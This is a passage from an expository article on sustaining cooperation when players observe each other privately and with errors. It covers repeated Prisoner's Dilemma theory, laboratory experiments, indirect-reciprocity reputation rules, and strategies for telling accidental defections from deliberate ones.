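Economists have found several ways around the argument, each of which rejects one of its premises. In Tadashi Sekiguchi's 1997 solution, the players are no longer certain of each other's first move, because each secretly chooses at random between permanent punishment and constant defection. Bob can now learn something from a bad signal, because Alice may really have defected.

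When 1% of moves are misread and δ = 0.52, the two strategies earn the same if each player chooses permanent punishment with probability 0.92. Suppose Bob chooses it and sees a defection in round 1. Because there was an 8% chance that Alice was a defector, only about 10% of such signals are misreadings. Bob therefore expects her to defect from then on, and defecting is his best reply, which makes the threat of punishment believable. If he sees cooperation, he becomes 99% confident that she will continue to cooperate. Each player earns an average of 2.77 points a round, compared with 3 for full cooperation.

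The same construction fails when players are more patient. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is so valuable that the two strategies earn the same only if permanent punishment has a probability of 7%. After many rounds of cooperation, a player would forgive a bad signal, since even a 50% chance that the partner is still cooperating would be worth the risk. Sekiguchi solves this by dividing the game into several interleaved games. If Alice and Bob play six separate games, with a round of each every sixth round, the discount factor within each game is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara extended this approach in 2002. Wolitzky describes such constructions as delicate and difficult to generalise.

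### Signals that are nearly public

George Mailath and Stephen Morris dropped the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose Alice and Bob both read a shared log that wrongly reports a failure in 1% of rounds, and each of them copies the log incorrectly once in 10,000 rounds. If Bob sees a failure, there is a 99% chance that Alice saw it too, so he can expect her to start punishing and should do the same, as in Green and Porter's cartel. If they instead made independent errors 1% of the time, the chance that Alice saw a failure would be 1%, whatever Bob saw.

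Mailath and Morris showed in 2002 that equilibria for public signals generally survive this small amount of private error if players strictly prefer the moves that the strategy prescribes and those moves depend only on a limited number of recent signals. The limited memory ensures that a discrepancy between the players' records eventually drops out of both. Their paper *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* examines what goes wrong without that limit. Permanent punishment, for instance, can fail because it may depend on a signal from the distant past that only one player remembers seeing.

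### Keeping the partner indifferent

Michele Piccione and, separately, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki rejected the third premise. In their equilibria, Bob acts differently after a bad signal even though he has learned nothing from it. He loses nothing by this, because cooperating and defecting earn him the same payoff. Each player chooses its probabilities of cooperating to keep the other indifferent in every round. Theorists call these equilibria "belief-free" because a player doesn't need to guess what the other saw to find a best reply.

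Take δ = 0.9 and a misreading rate of ε = 0.01. Suppose Alice starts by cooperating and always cooperates after seeing cooperation. After seeing a defection, she cooperates with probability a if she had cooperated herself and b if she had defected. Let Δ be how many more points Bob can expect from the rest of the game if Alice is about to cooperate than if she is about to defect. Defecting gains Bob 2 points when Alice cooperates and 1 point when she defects, and the reduced chance of her cooperating in the next round must cancel out each gain:

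δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − a)Δ = 2 and δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − b)Δ = 1.

Without errors, Δ would be 3, the difference between the reward and the sucker's payoff. Errors reduce it by ε/(1 − 2ε), to 2.99. The solution is a = 0.24 and b = 0.62, so Alice's strategy is (1, 0.24, 1, 0.62). The table shows that Bob cannot gain by defecting.

| Alice's move now | Bob's gain from defecting | Chance she cooperates next if he cooperates | Chance she cooperates next if he defects | Bob's later loss |
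|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0.992 | 0.249 | 0.743 × 2.99 × 0.9 = 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.372 × 2.99 × 0.9 = 1 |

Bob therefore averages 2.98 points a round whatever he does. If he uses the same strategy as Alice, she also averages 2.98. The formula for public signals gives the same figure when p is 0.99 and q is 0.01. As with public signals, the players deter defection by destroying value after a bad signal, so false alarms lower their scores.

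This strategy closely resembles generous tit-for-tat. With endlessly patient players and no errors, its four numbers would be 1, 1/3, 1, 2/3, while those of generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 are 1, 1/3, 1, 1/3. Against generous tit-for-tat, an opponent can't gain by alternating and loses by defecting constantly. Raising the last number to 2/3 removes that loss and makes every course of action equally good for the opponent. If defecting gained the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, a single value of q would make every course of action equally good, and the indifference strategy would be generous tit-for-tat with q at its upper limit.

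Indifference works badly for Alice when her partner really is a defector. A constant defector also earns 2.98 against her, while she earns 0.51. With later rounds weighted by δ in the same way, ordinary generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 limits a constant defector to 2.62.

*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) used strategies of this kind to prove a folk theorem for private signals, including independent ones, when players are patient and errors are rare. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proved that the theorem holds for almost all two-player games if each player can receive enough different signals. Errors need not be rare, and players need neither messages nor a public lottery. This result shows that patient players can cooperate with private signals, but it doesn't provide a simple rule for doing so.

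### Reporting what one saw

In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima dropped the assumption that players cannot communicate. In their models, each player publicly reports the signals it has received, sometimes after a delay, and the players base punishments on these reports instead of on their private signals.

Players might lie. The message tested in the previous section, "I meant to cooperate", was open to abuse because it served the sender. In Compte's and Kandori and Matsushima's equilibria, players report on each other instead. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, explains that players in these equilibria earn the same whether or not they report truthfully, but strictly prefer the moves they are supposed to make. Bob therefore loses nothing by reporting honestly what he saw Alice do, although he isn't rewarded for it.

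Harrington and Skrzypacz found that real cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to make each member's sales known to the others. The cartels also used sales between firms to transfer profits, much like the payments in the example above.

Reports can be useful even if each one is unreliable. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied markets where firms' sales rise and fall together while they charge similar prices, but less closely when one firm undercuts the rest. A mismatch between two honest reports is then evidence of cheating. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested whether people can use such evidence. The experiment made the signals about players' moves public, which has the same effect as honest reporting. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if the players had made the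 same move, and were independent otherwise. A mismatch therefore proved that somebody had defected, and it appeared after 68% of one-sided defections. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent.

The game continued with probability 0.8 after each round. In theory, this was high enough for players to sustain full cooperation by punishing a mismatch permanently, but too low for any cooperative equilibrium based on independent public signals. More than half of the participants with matching signals did base their choices on mismatches, but they cooperated no more than participants with independent signals. Most of them defected permanently after a mismatch, so they punished a great deal, while participants with independent signals excused many bad signals.

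Participants in both treatments could also chat for two minutes before each game. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) had earlier found that chatting beforehand produced very high cooperation at the start. Cooperation stayed high when players could observe moves perfectly. Bao and colleagues report that in the noisy games, cooperation fell steadily and substantially after the first round. An agreement made before the game reduces doubt about what the partner intends, but it can't settle what happened in a later round.

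### What people do with private signals

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect, public and private observation in one experiment. The figures below come from the paper's 2015 version. In the experiment, 206 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, each under one type of observation. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.9. Under perfect observation, players saw their partner's move. In the other two treatments, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Players in the public treatment saw both signals, so they also knew how their own move had appeared. Players in the private treatment saw only the signal of their partner's move.

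The researchers changed nothing else. A player's points depended on its own move and the signal it received, so players could not detect a false signal from their scores. In the perfect treatment, a lottery made the points equally unpredictable. The expected payoffs were the same in every treatment: 42.2 for mutual cooperation, 19.8 for mutual defection, 50.2 for defecting against a cooperator, and 11.8 for cooperating against a defector.

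| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |

The first three rows cover the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. With private signals, people cooperated about as often as they did with perfect observation. They cooperated less than people with public signals did, but the difference was statistically significant only in round 1, not over all rounds. With only four sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real 12-point difference over all rounds.

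Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used, by finding the mixture of strategies from a list of 15 that best explained their choices. The table shows the main strategies.

| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat that waits for two or three defections in a row | 26% | 35% | 12% |
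| Permanent punishment after one defection | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Permanent punishment after two or three in a row | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Running balance | 0% | 11% | 20% |

A player using the running balance starts at zero, adds one for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad one, keeping the total between −2 and 2. It cooperates unless the balance is negative. If the first two signals are good, the player keeps cooperating even after two bad ones. Good signals can also bring a negative balance back to zero, and the player then cooperates again.

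With private signals, people were slow to start punishing but also rather slow to stop. About half of the estimated strategies were lenient in both noisy treatments, compared with a third under perfect observation. But 20% of the strategies in the private treatment never returned to cooperation after punishing, compared with 6% in the public one, although this difference was not significant either. One plausible reason is that only players in the public treatment could see when their own move had appeared as a defection, and so could tell when the other player was retaliating.

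In theory, players should ignore a bad signal, but people punished anyway, most likely because the argument's first premise was false. With only 61% of players cooperating in round 1, a first bad signal correctly indicated defection about 85% of the time. Sekiguchi's players create this kind of doubt by choosing at random, but in a laboratory it comes from the mix of people. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that a single partner who randomises is equivalent to a population in which different people follow different fixed strategies.

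### Whether real agents could find these equilibria

An indifference strategy is easy to run, since Alice needs only four numbers and a source of random choices. Finding the right numbers is harder, because they depend on the payoffs, the partner's discount factor and the error rate. Suppose Alice sets hers for a 1% rate of misreading. Bob's best reply is to defect in every round if the true rate is 5%, and to cooperate in every round if it is zero. If Alice knows which he will do, his signals no longer affect what she expects, so she has no reason of her own to respond to them.

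People do not seem to behave as these equilibria require. In the simplest kind, the gap between a player's cooperation rates after good and bad signals must be smaller when signals are more accurate, because a partner who defects is then more likely to face the consequences. For Aoyagi and colleagues' payoffs, the gap should be 0.29 with perfect observation and 0.37 with either kind of noisy signal. They observed 0.35 with perfect observation, 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private ones, so people responded most strongly under perfect observation, where the response should have been weakest. Matsushima and Toyama found the same tendency in 2013 when they compared more and less accurate private signals. This evidence counts against the simplest indifference strategies but doesn't rule out more complicated ones that remember several rounds. The list of 15 strategies can't settle the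 question, because none of them randomises.

Evolution would not preserve indifference strategies either. In the example above, a constant defector earns 2.98 a round against an indifference player, exactly what two indifference players earn with each other. Against a defector, another defector earns 1 and an indifference player earns 0.51, so defectors earn more in any mixture of the two. Heller proved that no belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma passes even a very mild test of evolutionary stability. The particular equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed also fail it. Equilibria in which players report their signals do pass, as do some that rely on strongly correlated signals. Heller left open whether any stable form of cooperation exists when signals are independent and players do not communicate.

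Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi, however, showed in 2013 that belief-free equilibria are generally the only ones that survive small changes in how players observe each other. Heller combines the two results and suggests that constant defection is the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is robust to small changes in both observation and the opponents' behaviour.

Wolitzky also questions whether anyone would follow an indifference strategy. If Bob is exactly indifferent between two moves, even a slight preference for one, such as a dislike of effort on a particular day, should decide what he does, rather than a signal he knows to be false. Some of these equilibria may disappear once a model includes such small private preferences, though theorists do not yet fully understand when.

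All of these difficulties concern players who decide again after every signal whether punishing is worthwhile. A program that can't revise its rule doesn't face that decision. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/4, for example, retaliates against three quarters of the defections it sees, including those it sees by mistake when a faithful partner has cooperated. It would earn more against that partner by ignoring them. But a sufficiently patient partner who knows that the program will keep following its rule has a strict reason to cooperate, even if signals are private and errors are independent.

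## Reputation when observers disagree

In the games so far, Bob could lose Alice's cooperation only through something that happened between the two of them. In larger groups, agents also act on what they know of each other's dealings with third parties. A seller may turn away a buyer it has never met because the buyer once cheated somebody else. Under this system, which theorists call indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation, partly to protect their own. This allows strangers to cooperate even if they never meet twice, but an observer's mistake can lead others to refuse to help an agent that never wronged them.

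Most models use the donation game. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor either pays a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuses. Observers then update their opinions of the donor. The examples below use b = 5 and c = 1, as several of the studies do.

### Rules for judging a refusal

An assessment rule specifies how an observer should judge a donor's action. An action rule specifies how a donor should act on those judgments, usually by helping agents with a good reputation and refusing the rest. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest assessment rule, image scoring, which counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad.

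Under image scoring, donors who punish someone by refusing to help damage their own reputations. If Bob has a bad reputation and Alice refuses him, she gets a bad reputation too. The next donor refuses Alice and also gets a bad reputation, so one offence can set off a chain of refusals through a population. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies found that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation when donors sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

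Other rules also consider whether the recipient deserved help. The table shows the donor's new reputation under four rules.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

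Simple Standing applies the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat to a whole group, since refusing somebody in bad standing does no harm to one's own.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that use two labels and take account of the donor's action and both parties' earlier reputations. They found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight", which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Under all eight, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad reputation by refusing one, while a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay in good standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always shares the same opinion of each agent. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* extends their work by fully describing which rules are stable when actions or assessments are noisy, but it also assumes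 shared opinions.

### How one misjudgement spreads

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan all use Stern Judging and think well of one another. Alice then misreads one of Bob's gifts as a refusal and decides he is bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

| What happens next | Alice's verdict | Carol's and Dan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alice refuses Bob | Her refusal was justified | Alice is bad |
| Carol refuses Alice | Carol is bad | Carol's refusal was justified |
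| Dan helps Bob | Dan is bad, for helping a bad recipient | Dan is good |

Alice now thinks badly of the other three, and they think badly of her, although all four have applied the same rule correctly. The split is permanent because when Bob, Carol and Dan help each other, Alice sees bad agents helping bad agents, and when they refuse to help her, she sees them refusing someone who deserved help.

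This would not have happened if Bob had helped Carol before Alice had a chance to refuse him, because Alice would then have thought well of him again. Under a different rule, Simple Standing, Alice would approve of anyone who helped Bob, and the others could clear their names with her by helping one another.

### The leading eight with private opinions

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all eight rules without shared opinions. In the main simulations, 50 agents kept their own records of one another. Each bystander saw an action with probability 0.9, and everyone who learned of it independently misread it with probability 0.05. Agents tended to copy more successful ones, and each rule competed against agents who always helped and agents who always refused.

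The table's middle columns show where the rules differ in how they treat agents who already have a bad reputation. The next two columns show how often agents using each rule thought well of each other and of constant defectors, in a population divided equally among the three types. The last column gives each rule's long-run share when agents could change strategy.

| Rule | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Own kind seen as good | Defectors seen as good | Long-run share |
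|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Good | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | Bad | Good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | Good | Good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, Staying | Bad | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

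Four rules failed because they let defectors regain a good reputation by refusing to help other defectors. Once defectors were common, they had many chances to do this, and cooperative agents could not displace them. Judging survived half the time, but only because its users thought badly of everyone and never helped, which made them indistinguishable from defectors.

Stern Judging often performs best in models where observers share opinions, but here its judgments were no better than chance. Uchida and Sasaki had already proved in 2013 that this happens whatever strategies the population contains, according to *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022).

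Only L1, Consistent Standing and Staying supported any cooperation, and the cooperation rate typically stayed below 70%. Consistent Standing resisted both unconditional helpers and defectors, but it repaired disagreements so slowly that new errors arrived before the old ones had cleared. Even when everyone in the population used it and saw every action, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%. With the other two rules, as with generous tit-for-tat, unconditional helpers replaced the conditional ones, and defectors then replaced the unconditional helpers.

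In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) had found that conditional and unconditional helpers can coexist stably. Hilbe and colleagues also saw such mixtures when agents tried new strategies more often. With L1 and Staying, however, defectors could still invade the mixture by chance.

Some observers pay more attention than others, but Hilbe and colleagues gave them all the same error rate. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) treats accuracy as partly a personal trait and finds that the norm breaks down above a threshold error rate. Above that threshold, an agent gains nothing by judging others more carefully, because everyone else's opinions are already too unreliable.

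### Why opinions need to match

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, traced the conflict between the public and private models to the probability that Carol thinks well of Bob, given that Alice does. If this probability is no higher than the overall share of good opinions, Alice's and Carol's opinions are independent. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable in that case.

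The proof resembles the argument about private signals in two-player games. Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Carol watches. Alice's reputation with Carol depends on what Carol thinks of Bob. If opinions are independent, Alice can't infer Carol's opinion of Bob from her own, so she should ignore her own. If she gains more from a good reputation than she loses by helping, she does best to help everyone. Otherwise, she does best to help nobody.

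*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* derives the exact level of forgiveness at which helping and refusing give a player the same payoff. Under this rule, called "generous scoring", observers approve of every act of help and excuse a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, where b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. With b = 5 and c = 1, they excuse 80% of refusals. As with the indifference strategies for two players, nobody has a reason to deviate or to conform, so other strategies can spread by chance.

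Agents' opinions become correlated if they all watch the same events. Suppose everyone sees every action and independently misjudges 2% of them. Simple Standing then leads to about 96% cooperation, but it is stable only if b is less than about twice c. Most agents have good reputations, so a bad opinion of someone is often a mistake. If Alice thinks badly of Bob, there is about a one-half chance that Carol thinks well of him. Refusing to help Bob would therefore damage Alice's reputation with Carol about half the time, and Alice would lose b/2 on average. When b = 5 and c = 1, Alice gives up 1 by helping Bob but avoids an expected loss of 2.5, so she should help even those she thinks are bad. Unconditional helpers can then take over. A higher benefit therefore undermines cooperation here, although it makes cooperation easier to sustain in most models.

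Murase and Hilbe considered only rivals who act differently but judge the same way. Their proof also doesn't rule out a lasting mixture of several strategies.

### Forgiving bad reports

Generosity stops echoes of retaliation in tit-for-tat, but it can create disagreements about reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two forms of generosity with the leading eight rules. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes judges someone good when the rule requires a bad verdict. This lowered cooperation for every rule that had supported any. If Alice privately excuses a defector, she disagrees with everyone who hasn't, just as if she had judged by mistake, and she will think badly of them when they refuse to cooperate with the defector.

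Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps a recipient it still considers bad. Everyone can see the gift, so this creates fewer disagreements, but it also rewards defectors. Only Staying benefited, and cooperation was highest when its users helped bad recipients about 8% of the time. Even then, Staying users made up less than 30% of the population over the long run.

A more successful method is to keep a score instead of a single label. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which each observer adds a point for a good action and subtracts one for a bad action, within a range from −5 to 5. An agent counts as good if its score is at least zero, so an agent with the top score still counts as good after five bad reports in a row.

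Reputation scores with more levels protect agents much better from false reports. If an agent always helps deserving recipients and an observer misreads 5% of its actions, the observer wrongly considers it bad 5% of the time when there are only two labels. This falls to 0.26% with scores of −1, 0 and 1, and to about one in 47 million with the full range of scores.

In simulations with the same 5% error rate as before, L1, Consistent Standing and Staying each made up more than 80% of the population. Cooperation reached almost 90%, and remained above 80% when the error rate was 10%. Judging also recovered, though less fully. The four rules that let defectors regain a good reputation by refusing to cooperate with one another still lost to defectors. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a requirement to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's list: a rule must never give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing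 to cooperate with another bad agent.

A wide range of scores also protects agents who have stopped helping, and most of the successful rules did best with fewer than the eleven scores above. With only three scores, however, the share of Consistent Standing fell to 46%, compared with 89% under two labels.

These simulations included only constant helpers and constant defectors as rivals, and a subtler cheat could do better. Suppose an agent refuses 30% of deserving recipients while everyone else helps those they consider good. With 5% errors and eleven scores, others consider the cheat good 99% of the time. It earns 4.25 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, compared with 4.00 for an agent who always helps. With two labels, the same cheat would earn 2.70 and the constant helper 3.75. Scores protect honest agents from errors, but they also give cheats more opportunity to profit from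 occasional refusals, as a longer memory does in the two-player game.

### Comparing opinions

Observers can also reduce disagreement by talking. Murase and Hilbe analysed a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents form their opinions separately and then gossip. In each exchange, one agent copies another's opinion of a third. If h is the share of good opinions and h_G is the probability that Carol thinks well of Bob given that Alice does, gossip lasting for a time τ leads to

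1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

Gossip therefore leaves a fraction e^(−τ) of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. The table applies this to Stern Judging with 2% errors.

| Disagreement removed by gossip | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 11% | 56% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 96% |
| All | 98% |

With b = 5 and c = 1, Stern Judging becomes stable once gossip removes about 11% of the disagreement, but high cooperation requires removing much more of it.

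Gossip in this model makes opinions agree without making them more accurate. An agent is as likely to replace a true opinion with a false one as the reverse. If 2 of 50 observers wrongly think badly of Bob and gossip continues until everyone agrees, there is a 4% chance that all 50 will think badly of him. Real gossip may also be selective. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language-model agents decide whether to gossip based on how satisfied they were with somebody's behaviour, judged by their own values, and then choose whom to tell, so their reports are not a random sample of what they have seen.

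Observers can instead judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. If Carol knew that Alice believed Bob was bad, she could accept Alice's refusal to help him as justified, and the misjudgement would spread no further. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, call this empathy, and in their simulations of Stern Judging it led to as much cooperation as the best public record. But Alice can get out of helping by pretending to think badly of everyone she meets.

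### One record for everybody

A shared record of reputations removes disagreement. The models behind the leading eight in effect assume such a record, and *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) describes a common version in which a single observer judges each action and announces the verdict to everyone. That may have been realistic when news was rare and small parties of travellers carried it, but it also spreads any mistake the observer makes to everyone.

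Radzvilavicius and colleagues studied institutions in which several observers keep the records. A strict institution lists an agent as good only if every observer approves, while a tolerant one requires only one approval. Strict institutions worked best with Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and tolerant ones with image scoring and Shunning, under which a single dealing with a bad agent can otherwise start a chain of refusals. With the right approval threshold, all four rules in the first table supported high cooperation, and two observers were usually enough.

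Choosing between strict and tolerant institutions also means choosing which mistakes to risk. The next table assumes that observers judge the same action and each independently gets it wrong 2% of the time.

| Who keeps the record | Deserving agent listed as bad | Undeserving agent listed as good |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 2% | 2% |
| Two, and both must approve | 4% | 0.04% |
| Two, and either can approve | 0.04% | 4% |
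| Three, by majority | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The improvement depends on independent errors. If all three observers read the same faulty log, they are no better than one.

A shared record kept by a single observer is no more accurate than private judgement, but it concentrates the mistakes on fewer agents. With 50 agents, a 2% error rate and private opinions, an average of about one observer has just misjudged each agent, which can still get help from the other 48. With a shared record, about one agent at a time is wrongly recorded as bad, and all 49 others refuse to help it. That agent is much worse off, but everyone considers the refusals justified, so the mistake does not damage anyone else's reputation. Under Stern Judging, a shared record raises cooperation from 50% to 98%. Under Simple Standing, when everyone sees every action, it raises cooperation only from 96% to 98%, but it also removes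 the requirement that b be less than twice c.

Agents with their own opinions might not trust the record. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that under Stern Judging, a single agent who follows a strict institution can do better than its neighbours, so the practice spreads. Once everyone follows the record, an agent who relies on its own judgement does worse, because it sometimes refuses to help people whom everyone else considers good. This keeps the system stable, but a dissenter does just as badly when it is right and the record is wrong. Nobody gains by acting on better information, so correcting the record requires a separate procedure, such as an appeal.

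The model also assumes that the institution exists and is honest. *The social leverage effect* argues that record-keepers can be kept honest by concern for their own reputations, and cites Elinor Ostrom's observation that monitors of shared resources gain prestige by catching people who break the rules. This prestige gives monitors a reason to look for offences, but false accusations go unpunished unless somebody else checks their reports.

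## Accident or intention

Most of the rules so far respond to what an agent did, or seemed to do. An agent could instead consider what its partner meant to do, and punish only deliberate defections. Telling an accident from a choice is an attribution problem, which Bayes' rule solves for a single round.

### The odds of an accident

Suppose Bob means to cooperate in 95% of rounds, and each of his moves goes wrong with probability ε = 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds he means to cooperate 9,500 times, and 475 of those moves come out as defections. He means to defect 500 times, and 475 of those moves succeed. Alice therefore sees 950 defections, exactly half of them accidents. If Bob means to cooperate with probability p, the chance that a defection was an accident is

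εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

| Bob means to cooperate | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 4% | 17% | 31% |
| 95% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Bob's defection is more likely to be an accident only if his moves go wrong more often than he chooses to defect. The same defection from the same partner is therefore more likely to be deliberate on a reliable network than on an unreliable one.

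Whether a second defection gives Alice more information depends on what the 95% describes. If Bob makes a fresh choice every round, and Alice already knows how often he chooses to defect, she learns nothing about his first defection from his second. But suppose he is either a steady cooperator or a steady defector, and Alice is 95% sure that he is a cooperator. At ε = 0.05, each defection divides the odds that he is a cooperator by 19, and each cooperation multiplies them by 19. Her confidence in him falls to 50% after one defection and 5% after a second. If she starts out 99% sure, three defections in a row lower her confidence to 84%, then 22%, then 1%.

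Besides knowing the odds, Alice has to update her estimate of p based on Bob's record. If she excused every defection that was probably an accident and never revised her opinion of him, he could defect whenever he liked. The same problem undoes cooperation between players with private signals.

### Learning what is normal

Au and Nau took their approach from a British officer's story of the First World War. A salvo arrived while British and German infantry were keeping the peace, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. The British had reason to believe him because the apology fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

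Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), looks for the same kind of consistency. It first assumes that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, then records how the opponent responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If the opponent responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a firm rule. A move that breaks a firm rule starts a count. If the opponent obeys the rule the next time the same outcome comes up, DBS resets the count to zero and treats the departure as noise. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version, DBS concludes that the opponent has changed and starts learning new rules. In each round, it chooses the move it expects to earn the most points over the next 60 rounds if its current rules hold.

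At 10% noise, a loyal partner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule five times in a row by accident. Accidents distort running averages more easily. In a 200-round match at that noise level, there is an 84% chance that two of a player's moves in a row go wrong, which can noticeably shift an average that gives most weight to recent rounds. Au and Nau also entered a program that used only such averages, with some added forgiveness. It placed around 30th in three runs of the tournament and around 70th in the other two.

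The 2005 tournament had 165 entries and 10% noise. All nine versions of DBS finished in the top 25, seven of them in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that each had 19 accomplices. The accomplices recognised their leader by its opening moves, let it exploit them and defected against everyone else. The next table compares DBS with two simpler strategies. Its last two columns cover matches against the 105 programs that didn't belong to such teams.

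| | Rank | Points per match | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS (best version) | 3rd | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30th | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33rd | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

DBS reached mutual cooperation about as often as tit-for-two-tats did, but lost less to defectors.

DBS, a human-designed strategy, came first of 176 strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament with 5% noise and 12th in their tournament without noise. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found it the strongest existing strategy against a library of 239 opponents at noise levels from 1% to 10%. However, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* reports that DBS ranked highly only in tournaments without noise, perhaps because that study's noisy tournaments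 varied more in their opponents and conditions.

DBS depends on opponents with regular habits. A player that decides at random has no firm rules to break, so DBS has to rely on averages. DBS also plans its moves as if the opponent's rules would never change, which is a problem when the opponent adapts to it. Hutter built a learning strategy that outscored DBS at every noise level, but he warned that it lacked two properties that tournaments hardly test. It didn't reliably cooperate with a copy of itself when noise was high, and it didn't ensure that an opponent who understood it would do best by cooperating.

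Au and Nau themselves pointed out another weakness of DBS. If a "hypocrite" played tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defected without provocation, DBS could not distinguish those defections from noise.

### When people can see intentions

Rand and colleagues used the same repeated game as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, with errors in one move in eight, and reused some of that experiment's results for comparison. Some participants saw only the move their partner had actually played. Others also saw the move the partner had chosen, so they didn't have to guess whether a defection was intended. A third group played without errors. The table shows how often people cooperated at each ratio of the partner's benefit to the cooperator's cost.

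| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

When people could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated about as much as they did without errors, although they still lost points to accidents. Noise therefore reduced cooperation mostly because people did not know why a partner had defected.

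When a partner's choice differed from their actual move, participants' next move matched the choice in 82% of cases. Rand and colleagues estimated that roughly 70 to 80% of participants ignored actual moves. The others used them differently depending on the payoffs. At the lower benefit, about 15% of participants were punitive, counting an accidental defection against their partner but giving no credit for an accidental cooperation. At the higher benefit, about 19% were tolerant and retaliated only if the partner had chosen to defect and actually defected.

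People also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions, mostly looking back only one round. This suggests that people in the earlier experiment often waited for a second or third defection partly to work out what a partner had meant.

### Agents that infer each other's intentions

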